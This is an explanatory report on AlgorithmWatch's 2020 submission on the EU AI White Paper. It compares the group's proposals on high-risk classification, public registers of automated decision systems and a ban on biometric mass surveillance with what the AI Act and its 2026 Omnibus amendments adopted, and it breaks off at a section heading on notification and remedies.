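# AlgorithmWatch's 2020 submission on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

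## What did the Commission propose in 2020, and what did AlgorithmWatch answer?

The European Commission is the executive arm of the European Union (EU) and drafts its laws. On 19 February 2020 it published a white paper on artificial intelligence (AI), which set out policy options ahead of any law, and asked governments, companies, researchers and the public for comments. AlgorithmWatch (2020), a non-profit research and advocacy group based in Berlin, replied in June with a five-page position paper. The Commission did not publish a draft law, the AI Act, until April 2021, and the EU adopted an amended version in 2024.

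### Two aims in one document

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks of some of its uses. The chapter on an "ecosystem of excellence" covers the first aim. It lists six actions, including skills programmes, help for small firms and a partnership with industry, and sets a goal of attracting more than €20 billion of investment a year over the following decade. The Commission also thought it essential that public administrations, hospitals and transport services "rapidly begin to deploy" AI products, and planned an "Adopt AI programme" to help them buy the systems.

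The chapter on an "ecosystem of trust" deals with regulation. The Commission recognised that EU rules on data protection, equal treatment and product safety already applied to AI. But opaque systems make breaches hard to notice and harder to prove, and the rules had gaps. General product safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. The Commission concluded that a new law specifically on AI "may be needed".

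That conclusion was cautious compared with von der Leyen's earlier plans. In *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, AlgorithmWatch's reaction on publication day, Nicolas Kayser-Bril recalled that Ursula von der Leyen had announced plans to regulate AI within 100 days of becoming Commission president. She instead presented options on day 80.

### The test for high-risk systems

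The European Commission wanted binding requirements that would not overburden companies, small ones especially. Its answer was to impose them, in principle, only on "high-risk" applications. An application would count as high-risk if it met two criteria together:

- Its sector is one where significant risks are likely, given what people typically do there. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission would review the list from time to time. Its examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts, social security and employment services.
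- The particular use is also likely to create significant risks. Here one could look at the effect on people: legal or similarly significant consequences, injury, death, serious damage, or effects that they cannot reasonably avoid.

The White Paper gives the example of a hospital's appointment system. The system meets the first criterion because healthcare is a listed sector, but it fails the second because a fault in the scheduling software would not normally do enough harm to justify legislation. The new requirements would therefore not apply to it. A dangerous use in an unlisted sector also fails the test, and AlgorithmWatch's objection starts with such uses.

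The Commission saw part of this problem and allowed for exceptions. AI used in recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, would always be high-risk, whatever the sector. So would remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies", which the Commission did not define. Remote biometric identification means picking out people at a distance in a public space by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. The Commission said it might also add uses that affect consumer rights. AI that was not high-risk would stay under existing law, with a voluntary quality label for companies that wanted one.

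For the high-risk group the Commission listed six kinds of requirement:

1. Training data broad enough to cover dangerous situations, and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination.
2. Records of the data and methods that developers used to build and test the system, and in some cases the data sets themselves.
3. Information about the system and its use.
4. Robustness and accuracy, including reproducible results and resistance to attack.
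5. Human oversight, in a form that depends on the use. An official might have to confirm the refusal of a social security benefit before it takes effect, while for a refused credit card a later review by a person could be enough.
6. Special requirements for particular applications, such as remote biometric identification.

Under the sixth heading, the Commission proposed little that was new. It restated the limits that data protection law already set and promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, if any, that could justify remote biometric identification in public places.

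Before a high-risk system reached the market, an assessment would check whether it met the requirements that could be tested at that stage. National authorities would monitor the system afterwards.

### What the White Paper offered on transparency

Under two of the six headings, records and information, the European Commission proposed who should be told what about a system. Authorities could ask for the records, in particular to test or inspect a system, with protection for trade secrets where necessary. Deployers, the organisations or people who put a system to use, would learn its purpose, limits and expected accuracy. The Commission added that this information "may also be relevant" to the people affected, but did not propose requiring anyone to give it to them. Members of the public would have a right to know that they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious.

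This last duty covers chatbots, but it does not obviously cover a welfare claimant whose file a program scores, since the claimant never interacts with the program. The Commission also did not require a public register of the systems that authorities use. It did say that people harmed by any AI system, not only a high-risk one, should have effective judicial redress. But people have to know about a system before they can go to court over it, and the listed requirements did little to ensure that they would.

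### How the consultation worked

The consultation opened with the White Paper's publication, and the original deadline was 19 May 2020. Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020) reports two extensions, first to 31 May and then to 14 June.

Respondents filled in an online questionnaire and could attach their own paper. The questions appear in *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the form completed by ACT, a trade association for app developers. The three sections cover measures to promote AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. Respondents answered most questions with a rating from 1 to 5 or a choice from a list, and could write up to 500 characters in each comment box.

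The form gave critics of the White Paper some room to disagree. It asked whether new obligations should apply only to high-risk applications, and it let respondents answer that biometric identification should never be allowed in publicly accessible spaces. It gave them less room on transparency. Respondents rated six possible requirements: the White Paper's first five and "clear liability and safety rules". A register was not among them, and ACT's copy of the form has no comment box under that question. AlgorithmWatch's recommendation on registers is several times too long for a 500-character comment box anyway, so a group with a proposal of that kind had to upload it as a file.

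The European Commission received over 1,200 responses to the questionnaire, as well as written papers, from inside and outside the EU, but was not bound by them. According to its results page, officials would analyse the replies, carry out a detailed impact assessment and then present a proposal. The next public step was an initial impact assessment, published on 23 July 2020. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) lists four options under study, from no change to binding criteria for all applications. The Commission took another round of comments until 10 September. So when AlgorithmWatch wrote its submission, the Commission had not formally decided whether to propose a law.

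### AlgorithmWatch and its preferred term

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit company founded by Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig. In its *Mission Statement*, the group set out to analyse how algorithmic decisions affect people, explain them to the general public, connect experts from different fields and help develop rules and oversight.

The research behind AlgorithmWatch's submission was mostly a survey of systems already in use, *Automating Society 2019* (2019), which covers twelve member states and the EU level. Its cases include a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, a Danish one for identifying children at risk of neglect, and a Finnish service that built personality profiles of job applicants from their private emails. AlgorithmWatch presented the survey at the European Parliament in January 2019, at the invitation of three members from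 different political groups. When the White Paper came out, it was preparing a second edition with sixteen country studies and a focus on the public sector.

In the submission, AlgorithmWatch relied on this work to state that many such systems limit people's access to public goods and services and infringe fundamental rights. The 2019 survey is good evidence that the systems existed but weaker evidence of how much harm they did, because contributors had about five days each and could not do investigative work or file freedom of information requests. The editors called it an "explorative study" and answered "It depends" to the question of whether automation is a bad thing.

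The survey also gives three reasons why the group speaks of automated decision-making (ADM) where the Commission speaks of AI. First, "AI" is a fuzzy term that covers many disputed ideas. Second, the word "intelligence" suggests a human-like autonomy and intention that machines should not get credit for. Third, a simple rule-based scoring system, which most definitions of AI would leave out, can still have a major impact on someone's life.

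In the submission AlgorithmWatch defined an ADM system as a chain of five activities:

- designing the procedures for gathering data;
- collecting the data;
- developing algorithms to analyse it;
- interpreting the results according to a model that humans have defined;
- acting automatically on that interpretation, again according to a human-defined model.

AlgorithmWatch also counted the social setting as part of the system. It gave the example of facial recognition. Even if engineers could make the technology accurate, using it for indiscriminate surveillance of whole populations would remain unacceptable. Assessing only the software would miss this problem.

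A strict reading of the fifth step would exclude programs that only advise an official, which AlgorithmWatch clearly did not intend. The 2019 survey explicitly includes decision support, and elsewhere in the submission the group refers to decisions made "with the assistance of" an ADM system.

The European Commission planned rules for "products and services relying on AI" and named data and algorithms as the main elements of AI. This is narrower than AlgorithmWatch's focus on a whole decision process and its social setting. The two are closer on simple rule-based systems, because the Commission's expert group had already written a definition of AI that includes systems using symbolic rules. The White Paper left the final legal definition open. AlgorithmWatch did not ask the Commission to change the name or the object of the law. It used its own term, "ADM systems", through most of the paper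 and wrote "AI/ADM" in some places, mainly in the passages on registers and centres of expertise.

### The submission in outline

AlgorithmWatch welcomed the Commission's effort to regulate. Its main complaint was that the "overall narrative" of the White Paper suggested "a worrisome reversal of EU priorities", with global competitiveness ahead of fundamental rights. It presented this as a shared concern, citing *Submission to the Consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020) by Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. ECNL (2020), another civil society group, made the same charge in almost the same words.

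AlgorithmWatch quoted nothing from the White Paper to support the charge, but Access Now quoted the Commission's remark that a lack of trust is "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". Access Now took this to mean that the EU primarily wanted more AI and was willing to make it trustworthy for that reason. The White Paper also supports this reading where it says that a regulatory framework would build trust and "therefore speed up the uptake of the technology". In January, Fortune (2020) had reported on a draft that mentioned a temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces. Officials did not recommend the ban, partly because, according to the draft, it might hamper the technology's "development and uptake".

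But the European Commission also called an ecosystem of trust "a policy objective in itself", and wrote that its framework must ensure compliance with the rules protecting fundamental rights. It never ranked competitiveness above those rights. The charge accurately describes the document's emphasis, which is roughly how AlgorithmWatch put it. It does not describe the law that followed well, at least by the Commission's own account. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) says that the draft AI Act was meant to implement the second of the two aims, the one about risks.

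After its complaint about priorities, AlgorithmWatch called for a different risk test, made four "key recommendations" on transparency and remedies, and supported a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

| Subject | What the Commission offered in the White Paper | What AlgorithmWatch asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk test | Sector and use must both involve significant risk, with some exceptions | Clear criteria for a significant impact on an individual, a group or society |
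| Public knowledge of systems | Records for authorities, information for deployers, notice to people dealing with a machine | Public registers of the ADM systems that the public sector uses, under an EU legal duty |
| Remedies | Effective judicial redress | A stronger right to inspect systems and their documentation, and affordable, effective remedies |
| Expertise | A network of national authorities, perhaps with a committee of experts | Independent national centres of expertise without regulatory powers |
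| Data for researchers | Nothing among the six requirements | Legally binding access to data for public interest research |
| Biometric identification in public places | Always high-risk, with a European debate on when to allow it | A ban on biometric processing that could amount to mass surveillance |

AlgorithmWatch shared some of these positions with other groups. It made the calls for registers and for centres of expertise jointly with Access Now, and their two submissions share whole sentences on the registers. Access Now credited AlgorithmWatch with the criteria for a new risk test. AlgorithmWatch's submission lists the biometric ban under "Further recommendations we support", where it endorses a campaign by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups.

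AlgorithmWatch's five-page submission is about which systems the rules should cover and who should be able to find out about them. It leaves out much of what the Commission had asked about. AlgorithmWatch took no position on liability, the voluntary label or the assessment of systems before they reach the market, and it did not discuss what standards of accuracy or human oversight a system should meet.

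## Which systems did AlgorithmWatch want treated as high-risk or banned?

The White Paper proposed judging a system's risk first by its sector and then by its particular use. AlgorithmWatch objected to the first step because a system in a sector that wasn't on the list would escape all the new binding requirements, however dangerous its use. The test could therefore wrongly class as low-risk some systems that harm people or restrict their access to resources and their participation in society. AlgorithmWatch wanted the Commission to start from the potential harm instead.

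The European Commission used two cumulative criteria because it thought they would keep the rules targeted and provide legal certainty. However, this approach requires someone to foresee every sector in which AI could do serious harm. AlgorithmWatch named two systems that it expected the Commission to miss.

### VioGén

Police in Spain have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported gender-based violence will be attacked again. According to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* by Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, the program gives each answer in a questionnaire a preset weight and adds up the results to reach a risk level. The woman's protection depends on that level. Officers can raise it, but Eticas found that they keep the program's result in 95% of cases.

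The obvious danger is a rating that is too low. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a court to stop her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because the police had estimated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed the children.

In a sample of domestic violence homicides in Spain from 2010 to 2022, VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 victims at negligible or low risk, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. Most women get a low rating, so that number alone makes the system look worse than it is. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Spain had 92,000 active cases in 2024 and that VioGén put 83% of them at little risk. If the split was similar in earlier years, the 17% of women with higher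 ratings accounted for 44% of the deaths, and their risk of death was nearly four times that of the others. The true gap may be larger, since police protection probably saved some of the higher-rated women. The ratings are therefore informative, but more than half of the victims were in the groups that the police had least reason to protect.

In its own article on VioGén, AlgorithmWatch writes that the system has "reasonable performance indexes" and that nobody believes things would be better without it. But a program that largely determines how much police protection a woman gets needs rules on accuracy, records and human oversight even if it works fairly well.

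It is less certain that VioGén would have failed the sector criterion. The Commission's note on the public sector does not mention policing, but the Commission wrote only that the sector "could include areas like" asylum and the judiciary, and nobody had drafted the final list yet. A judge had also relied on a VioGén rating, which brings the system close to the judiciary. The exceptions would have been little help, because VioGén has nothing to do with recruitment or biometric identification, and it would be a stretch to call a police questionnaire "intrusive surveillance". AlgorithmWatch had found a real gap in the Commission's examples, but its claim that VioGén would "most likely" fall through the cracks was a guess about the final list.

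### Ghostwriter

AlgorithmWatch described Ghostwriter only as "an application to detect exam fraud", without explaining how it worked or who used it. A falsely accused student could lose a grade, a qualification or a place on a course. That could well meet the White Paper's second criterion, which covered legal or similarly significant effects.

Ghostwriter is the better example of a system that fails the first criterion, because education appears in neither the Commission's main examples nor its note on the public sector. None of the exceptions covers exams.

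Adding policing and education to the Commission's list would have covered both systems but not answered the general objection, because a dangerous use in another unlisted sector would not be covered until the law was revised. The Commission had partly conceded the objection by proposing to treat recruitment software as high-risk in every sector, which makes sense only if a use can be dangerous wherever it occurs.

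### The three replacement criteria

AlgorithmWatch asked for "clear and coherent criteria" for judging when a system's effect on a person, a group or society as a whole is significant. It suggested considering:

1. the system's potential impact on people's life chances and social participation;
2. the number of people whom its decisions concern;
3. whether the decisions rest on correlation or causality.

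The first criterion matters most. Ghostwriter clearly meets it, since exam results shape later opportunities, and it applies in any sector. AlgorithmWatch illustrated it by contrasting recruitment software with traffic lights. The contrast is odd, because a faulty traffic light can kill people, and it suggests that the group was thinking mainly of jobs, benefits and education, and less of physical safety. The Commission had expressly included injury and death under its second criterion. VioGén, where the worst outcome is a killing, fits the first criterion only if "life chances" include survival.

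The number of people affected is a sensible measure of harm to society, but it works badly as a condition. Suppose a town uses a program to advise on taking children into care, and the program assesses twenty families a year. The possible harm is extremely severe, but the system would score close to zero on the second criterion. AlgorithmWatch did not explain how to combine the scores. Its wording gives a partial answer, since a significant impact on "an individual" was supposed to be enough. Read that way, a system is not exempt because it affects few people, though affecting many can make a case more serious.

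The third criterion, whether decisions are based on correlation, is the weakest because it would cover nearly all machine learning, harmless or dangerous. The White Paper itself describes machine learning as a set of techniques that "learn through correlations", and a spam filter relies on them as much as a program that predicts crime. AlgorithmWatch had some reason to write that decisions based on correlation "obviously raise more concerns", since a person whom a program marks down for resembling other people has done nothing that they could correct or disprove. But the criterion could also understate the risk of harmful systems that use no statistics. For example, an authority might stop someone's benefits under a badly written fixed rule. That would be hard to square with AlgorithmWatch's view that simple rule-based systems can have a major impact too.

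AlgorithmWatch had complained that the Commission's approach lacked clarity, but its own alternative was less clear. Under the Commission's approach, a company could check whether its sector was on a list, whereas AlgorithmWatch's criteria had no thresholds or weights for deciding whether a product's impact was "significant". The criteria make more sense as advice to whoever draws up a list of dangerous uses.

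### The 2021 proposal

Similar criteria have roughly that role in the European Commission's draft law of April 2021, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*. The Commission dropped the general sector criterion. Under Article 6, a system was high-risk if it was a product that already needed an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as certain machines or medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. A system was also high-risk if it had one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

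VioGén closely matches the first law enforcement entry in that annex, which covers police systems for "making individual risk assessments of natural persons" to assess, among other things, "the risk for potential victims of criminal offences".

Ghostwriter is harder to classify. The nearest entry in Annex III covered systems for "assessing students in educational and vocational training institutions". A tool that looks for cheating assesses students in a broad sense, but its developer could have argued that the entry meant grading. Annex III also included "safety components in the management and operation of road traffic", so the traffic light system that AlgorithmWatch had used as its low-impact example could be high-risk.

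Article 7 let the Commission add uses to Annex III later, and it set out the factors officials had to consider. Two of AlgorithmWatch's three criteria closely resemble some of those factors.

| AlgorithmWatch's criterion | Closest match in Article 7 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact on life chances and participation | Intensity of the harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Article 7 explicitly covers physical harm |
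| Number of people concerned | Extent of the system's use and its ability to affect many people | Very little |
| Correlation or causality | None | Article 7 has no criterion on how a system reaches its results |

The Commission also had to consider whether the system had already caused harm, whether people could opt out, how vulnerable they were, how reversible the outcome was, and what protection existing law gave them. These additions deal better with severe harm to a few people, because a death is irreversible however many other people the system affects. But Article 7 didn't set weights for the factors either, so the Commission still made the final judgement.

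A more important difference was that AlgorithmWatch wanted criteria that would decide whether a given system was high-risk, while the proposal used criteria only to guide changes to the list. The proposal also kept part of the sector criterion. The Commission could add a use only if it belonged to one of the eight existing areas and was at least as risky as the uses already listed. A dangerous system outside those areas would not be classified as high-risk until Parliament and the member states changed the law.

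### The adopted list and its exemption

The EU kept this structure in the final AI Act but rewrote many of the entries. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the adopted list. VioGén now matches an entry on assessing "the risk of a natural person becoming the victim of criminal offences", and a separate entry covers the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The education section has a new entry for systems used for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests", which covers exam fraud far more directly than the 2021 text did. The entry may not cover tools that check work after students hand it in, and AlgorithmWatch did not specify whether Ghostwriter worked that way.

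VioGén could still fall outside the definition of AI. The 2021 proposal included "statistical approaches" among AI techniques, which would have covered a weighted questionnaire. The adopted definition, as quoted in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, requires a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital to the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It is debatable whether adding up preset weights counts as inference, particularly if statisticians derived those weights from past cases. AlgorithmWatch wanted to regulate the whole automated decision process, which would have avoided this question.

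Lawmakers also added an exemption that was not in the 2021 proposal. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers four situations:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something that a person has already done;
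- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or reliability.

This moves the law a little closer to AlgorithmWatch's approach, since a system's actual impact now matters as well as its category of use. But impact can only be grounds for taking a system off the list, and the provider makes the first assessment. VioGén would have trouble qualifying for removal because it evaluates individuals, and given the 95% figure, it is hard to argue that its ratings do not influence decisions. The provider of an exam tool might have a better chance if the tool did no profiling and only flagged papers for a teacher to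 check.

### The ban on biometric mass surveillance

AlgorithmWatch wanted some systems banned because it thought no requirements would be enough. The Commission had proposed to treat remote biometric identification as high-risk, which meant it would be legal once it met the rules. AlgorithmWatch argued that biometric technologies, including facial recognition, "clear the path to indiscriminate mass surveillance". It backed EDRi's call to stop all biometric processing in public spaces that could amount to such surveillance, and asked the Commission to ban these systems "from the outset".

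AlgorithmWatch also regretted the loss of a weaker measure, the temporary ban on facial recognition in the leaked draft of the White Paper. Officials had considered a ban "for a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)", covering both public authorities and private companies, to give them time to develop a method for assessing the technology's impact and ways to manage the risks. Such a pause makes sense if better methods might one day make the technology acceptable. But AlgorithmWatch held that mass surveillance would remain unacceptable even with accurate software, so a pause could only have delayed it.

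In Article 5 of the 2021 proposal, the Commission included a ban, but a much narrower one:

- It covered only "real-time" identification. Police could still run recorded footage through a facial recognition system later, which counted as high-risk.
- It applied only to law enforcement. A shop that compared its customers' faces with a watchlist was outside the ban.
- It prohibited the use of such systems, but not their sale.

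The police could use even live identification for three purposes: searching for specific victims of crime, including missing children; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The member state had to allow this in national law, and a court or an independent authority had to approve each use, although the police could start without approval in urgent cases.

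These exceptions are central to the disagreement because a camera system looking for one missing child has to compare the face of everyone who walks past. The Commission responded by limiting when and where such searches could happen and who could be sought, but those limits will not satisfy anyone who objects to the scanning itself. AlgorithmWatch did not define "mass surveillance", so it is unclear from its submission whether a search lasting one afternoon at one railway station would count. The proposal was weaker in one respect than the abandoned moratorium, which would have covered private companies too.

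The adopted Article 5 keeps the partial ban and tightens some of its terms. The exception for victims now covers abduction, human trafficking and sexual exploitation, as well as the search for missing persons. For suspects, the Act has its own list of offences, which must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Lawmakers also added bans on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and on systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Identification from recordings remains legal, but police generally need authorisation for it and may not use it in an untargeted way. AlgorithmWatch got more than the Commission had offered in 2020 or 2021, but not the comprehensive ban it had supported.

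### When the rules apply

The prohibitions in Article 5, including those on biometrics, have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed them. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

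The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Lawmakers attributed the later dates to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development.

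The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only makes traffic flow more efficiently no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material, with both bans taking effect on 2 December 2026. It did not change Annex III, the exemption in Article 6(3), the criteria in Article 7 or the biometric ban.

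If a provider put a system into service before the high-risk rules start, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union extended this exemption to further copies of the same unchanged model, so a company could keep selling an old exam tool to new private schools without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. AlgorithmWatch named VioGén in 2020 as a system that needed the high-risk requirements. If it counts as AI and its design stays the same, the Spanish police could use it until the 2030 deadline without meeting them.

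## What did it want made public, and how much of that became law?

AlgorithmWatch thought people must first be able to find out whether an authority is using an automated decision-making system. Without that, it wrote, all other efforts to reconcile these systems with fundamental rights "are doomed to fail". This holds for court challenges, but less so for accuracy rules or bans, which can protect people who don't know about a system as long as an inspector enforces them.

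### The register

Together with Access Now, AlgorithmWatch asked for an EU law requiring every member state to set up a public register of the automated decision-making (ADM) systems in its public sector. Whoever was responsible for a system would have to disclose its purpose, explain its model (the "logic involved") and say who developed it. The list omits the name of the authority using the system, though a register of systems in use would make little sense without it.

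The register would also publish the results of algorithmic impact assessments, studies of a system's likely effects on people and their rights. AlgorithmWatch wanted all of this to be readable by ordinary people and also available as structured data in a standard format, so that a researcher could, for instance, compare every system one company had sold. It did not ask for a law requiring authorities to carry out the assessments.

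The duty to disclose would apply to the public sector "in all cases". This is broader than AlgorithmWatch's starting principle, which concerned systems that "significantly affect" people's rights. A town would have to register even the software that adjusts its traffic lights. The submission doesn't explain this breadth, but a good reason for it is that each authority would otherwise decide which of its own systems were significant, and outsiders could not dispute a decision about a system they had never heard of. AlgorithmWatch accepted that risk for private companies, which would have to disclose a system only if its impact was significant.

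People can learn from a register that a city uses a program, but not whether the program played a part in their own case. AlgorithmWatch therefore backed a recommendation by the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights that public authorities notify people without delay when the output of an AI system solely or significantly informs a decision about them. But someone flagged by a fraud program may never receive a decision if the investigation finds no fraud, so they could learn about the program only from the register.

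### The database in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission's draft AI Act included a public database, but it was a list of products. Article 51 required providers to register the high-risk systems listed in Annex III before selling them or putting them into service. Deployers did not have to register anything. Under Article 60, the Commission would run the database and make it open to the public.

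The entries listed in Annex VIII of the draft included the provider's name, the system's trade name and purpose, the countries where it was available and, except for police and migration systems, the instructions for use. The annex had no separate entry for the system's logic or for an impact assessment.

The Commission's draft also did not provide for the notification AlgorithmWatch wanted. Article 52 required notice to people who interacted with an AI system or were subject to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and a label on deepfakes. It did not require notice to people such as welfare claimants whose files a program scores in the background.

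Suppose three cities in one country buy the same program from a company and use it to choose welfare claimants for fraud checks. Annex III covers systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce or reclaim them, so the program would probably count as high-risk.

Under AlgorithmWatch's scheme, a resident could learn from the national register that her city used the program, what the program was for, roughly how it worked and who made it. If the city had assessed the program's impact, she could also read the results. Under the 2021 proposal, she would find one entry, from the company, naming the country but none of the three cities, so she would have to ask her own city whether it used the program.

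A city that had built the program itself, however, would have had to register it, because the European Commission defined "provider" to include a public authority that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. The proposal would therefore have made public which authorities used systems they had built, but not which used systems they had bought, and nothing suggests that bought systems are safer.

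### What the adopted law added

Lawmakers closed much of this gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, the provider must still register the system, but a public authority must now also register itself, select the system in the database and record its use before using a high-risk system from Annex III. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the authority's entry links to the provider's, which must contain a "basic and concise description" of the system's data and operating logic. In the example, the resident would find her city and could follow the link to see what the program does.

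She could also read a summary of the city's fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 of the AI Act introduced. Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry out this assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm it could do to them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The law goes further than the submission here by making the assessment itself compulsory. However, the public sees only a summary of the findings, and the authority that wants to use the system writes both the assessment and the summary.

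| | AlgorithmWatch's register | 2021 proposal | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who registers | Those responsible for the system | Providers | Providers, and public authorities as deployers |
| Which systems | All ADM in the public sector; private systems with a significant impact | High-risk uses in Annex III | The uses in Annex III, including systems that providers consider exempt; critical infrastructure only in national registers |
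| Logic | Yes | No separate entry | Basic description, for high-risk systems |
| Impact assessment | Results, where an authority has done one | No | Summary from public authorities |
| Which authority uses it | Implied | Only if the authority is the provider | Yes, with exceptions for police, migration and critical infrastructure |
| Police and migration systems | No exception | Public, without instructions for use | Non-public section |

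The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database confirms that private deployers still have no duty to register. They may do so voluntarily, under a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. So a company that uses someone else's recruitment software can stay out of the database, even though AlgorithmWatch named recruitment systems as an example of high impact.

The database also does not cover every public-sector system. An authority need not register a system that falls outside Annex III or the legal definition of AI, which excludes some simple rule-based systems.

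For policing, migration, asylum and border control, the adopted law is less open than the Commission's draft. Under Article 49, these systems are registered in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, the provider does not have to describe the data and the operating logic, and the police do not have to file a summary of their impact assessment. For example, if the Spanish police program VioGén counts as AI, it would have had a public entry under the 2021 proposal, but its entry under the AI Act will not be public.

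There is a case for keeping a system's technical details secret, since a suspect who knows exactly how it works may be able to evade it. That is a much weaker reason for hiding the fact that a police force estimates the risk to victims of domestic violence, especially since VioGén's existence is already public knowledge.

### Exempted systems and the Digital Omnibus

A provider that claims the exemption in Article 6(3) must still register its system under Article 49, which lets outsiders see who is relying on the exemption. The European Commission wanted to abolish this duty. Its *AI Omnibus* (2026), a presentation to member states, called the removal "proportionate and balanced" and said other strong safeguards would remain.

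The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty to register exempt systems and describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deletes two entries from the form, the short summary of why the system is exempt and the list of countries where it is available. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on, such as "narrow procedural task", and keep its full assessment for the authorities. A reader of the database will therefore know which exemption a company has claimed but will have little to judge the claim by. Public authorities do not have to register their use of an exempt system, so the database won't show where it is in use either.

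The Omnibus also left it unclear when registration starts. The European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, but the registration duty, Article 49, is in Section 5. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore treats the duty as formally applicable from 2 August 2026. But a news report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* said registration "appears" to have moved to the second half of 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the AI Act give 2 December 2027 for the obligations on Annex III systems in general.

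The later date fits the rest of the law better. The article that defines high-risk systems is in Section 1, so until December 2027 it is hard to say which systems Article 49 covers. Under the earlier date, a public authority would also have to summarise an impact assessment that Article 27, in Section 3, does not yet require. Still, the Omnibus does not expressly postpone Article 49, so a company that waits to register is relying on an interpretation.

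The database was not ready in August 2026. The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* was presented as the official database but labelled "POC", for proof of concept. Its public list, the Commission's *High-risk AI systems*, had 23 entries, several of them obviously tests. One, from a provider called "High Risk Test CY", listed "TESTING DATA" as the information its system used. Another listed an autonomous vehicle under access to essential services.

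The database will be incomplete when it launches. The August 2030 deadline for older public-sector systems probably covers registration too, so the systems AlgorithmWatch documented in 2019 could be among the last to appear.

### Do public registers work?

One objection to registers is that they take up officials' time and hardly anyone reads them. Amsterdam and Helsinki provided an early test in September 2020, three months after the submission, when they opened city registers that each began with only a handful of systems. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), warned that such registers could amount to "ethics theater". A city can look open by describing a few systems it has chosen itself, without the public debating whether it should use them at all.

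Making registration compulsory does not solve the problem by itself. In 2024, the United Kingdom made its national register of algorithmic tools in government mandatory for central departments. That November, The Guardian reported in *UK government failing to list use of AI on mandatory register* (2024) that no department had registered a system since the change. More records followed, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), counted only 33 by January 2025. A resident who searched the register and found nothing could not have ruled out that a program was involved in her case.

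The British experience supports enforcement more strongly than it counts against registers. It also suggests that counting visits from the public is the wrong way to measure registers' use. The Guardian's journalists and a parliamentary committee both used the British register, mostly to show what was missing from it. A register would have helped the contributors to AlgorithmWatch's hurried 2019 survey.

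The AI Act's design is less burdensome than AlgorithmWatch's. Under the submission, three cities with the same program might each have had to explain a model they bought and may not understand. The AI Act has the company explain it once, and each city links to that explanation. The city's remaining work is mainly the impact assessment, which it should want to do before buying a fraud detection program anyway.

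### Notification and remedies

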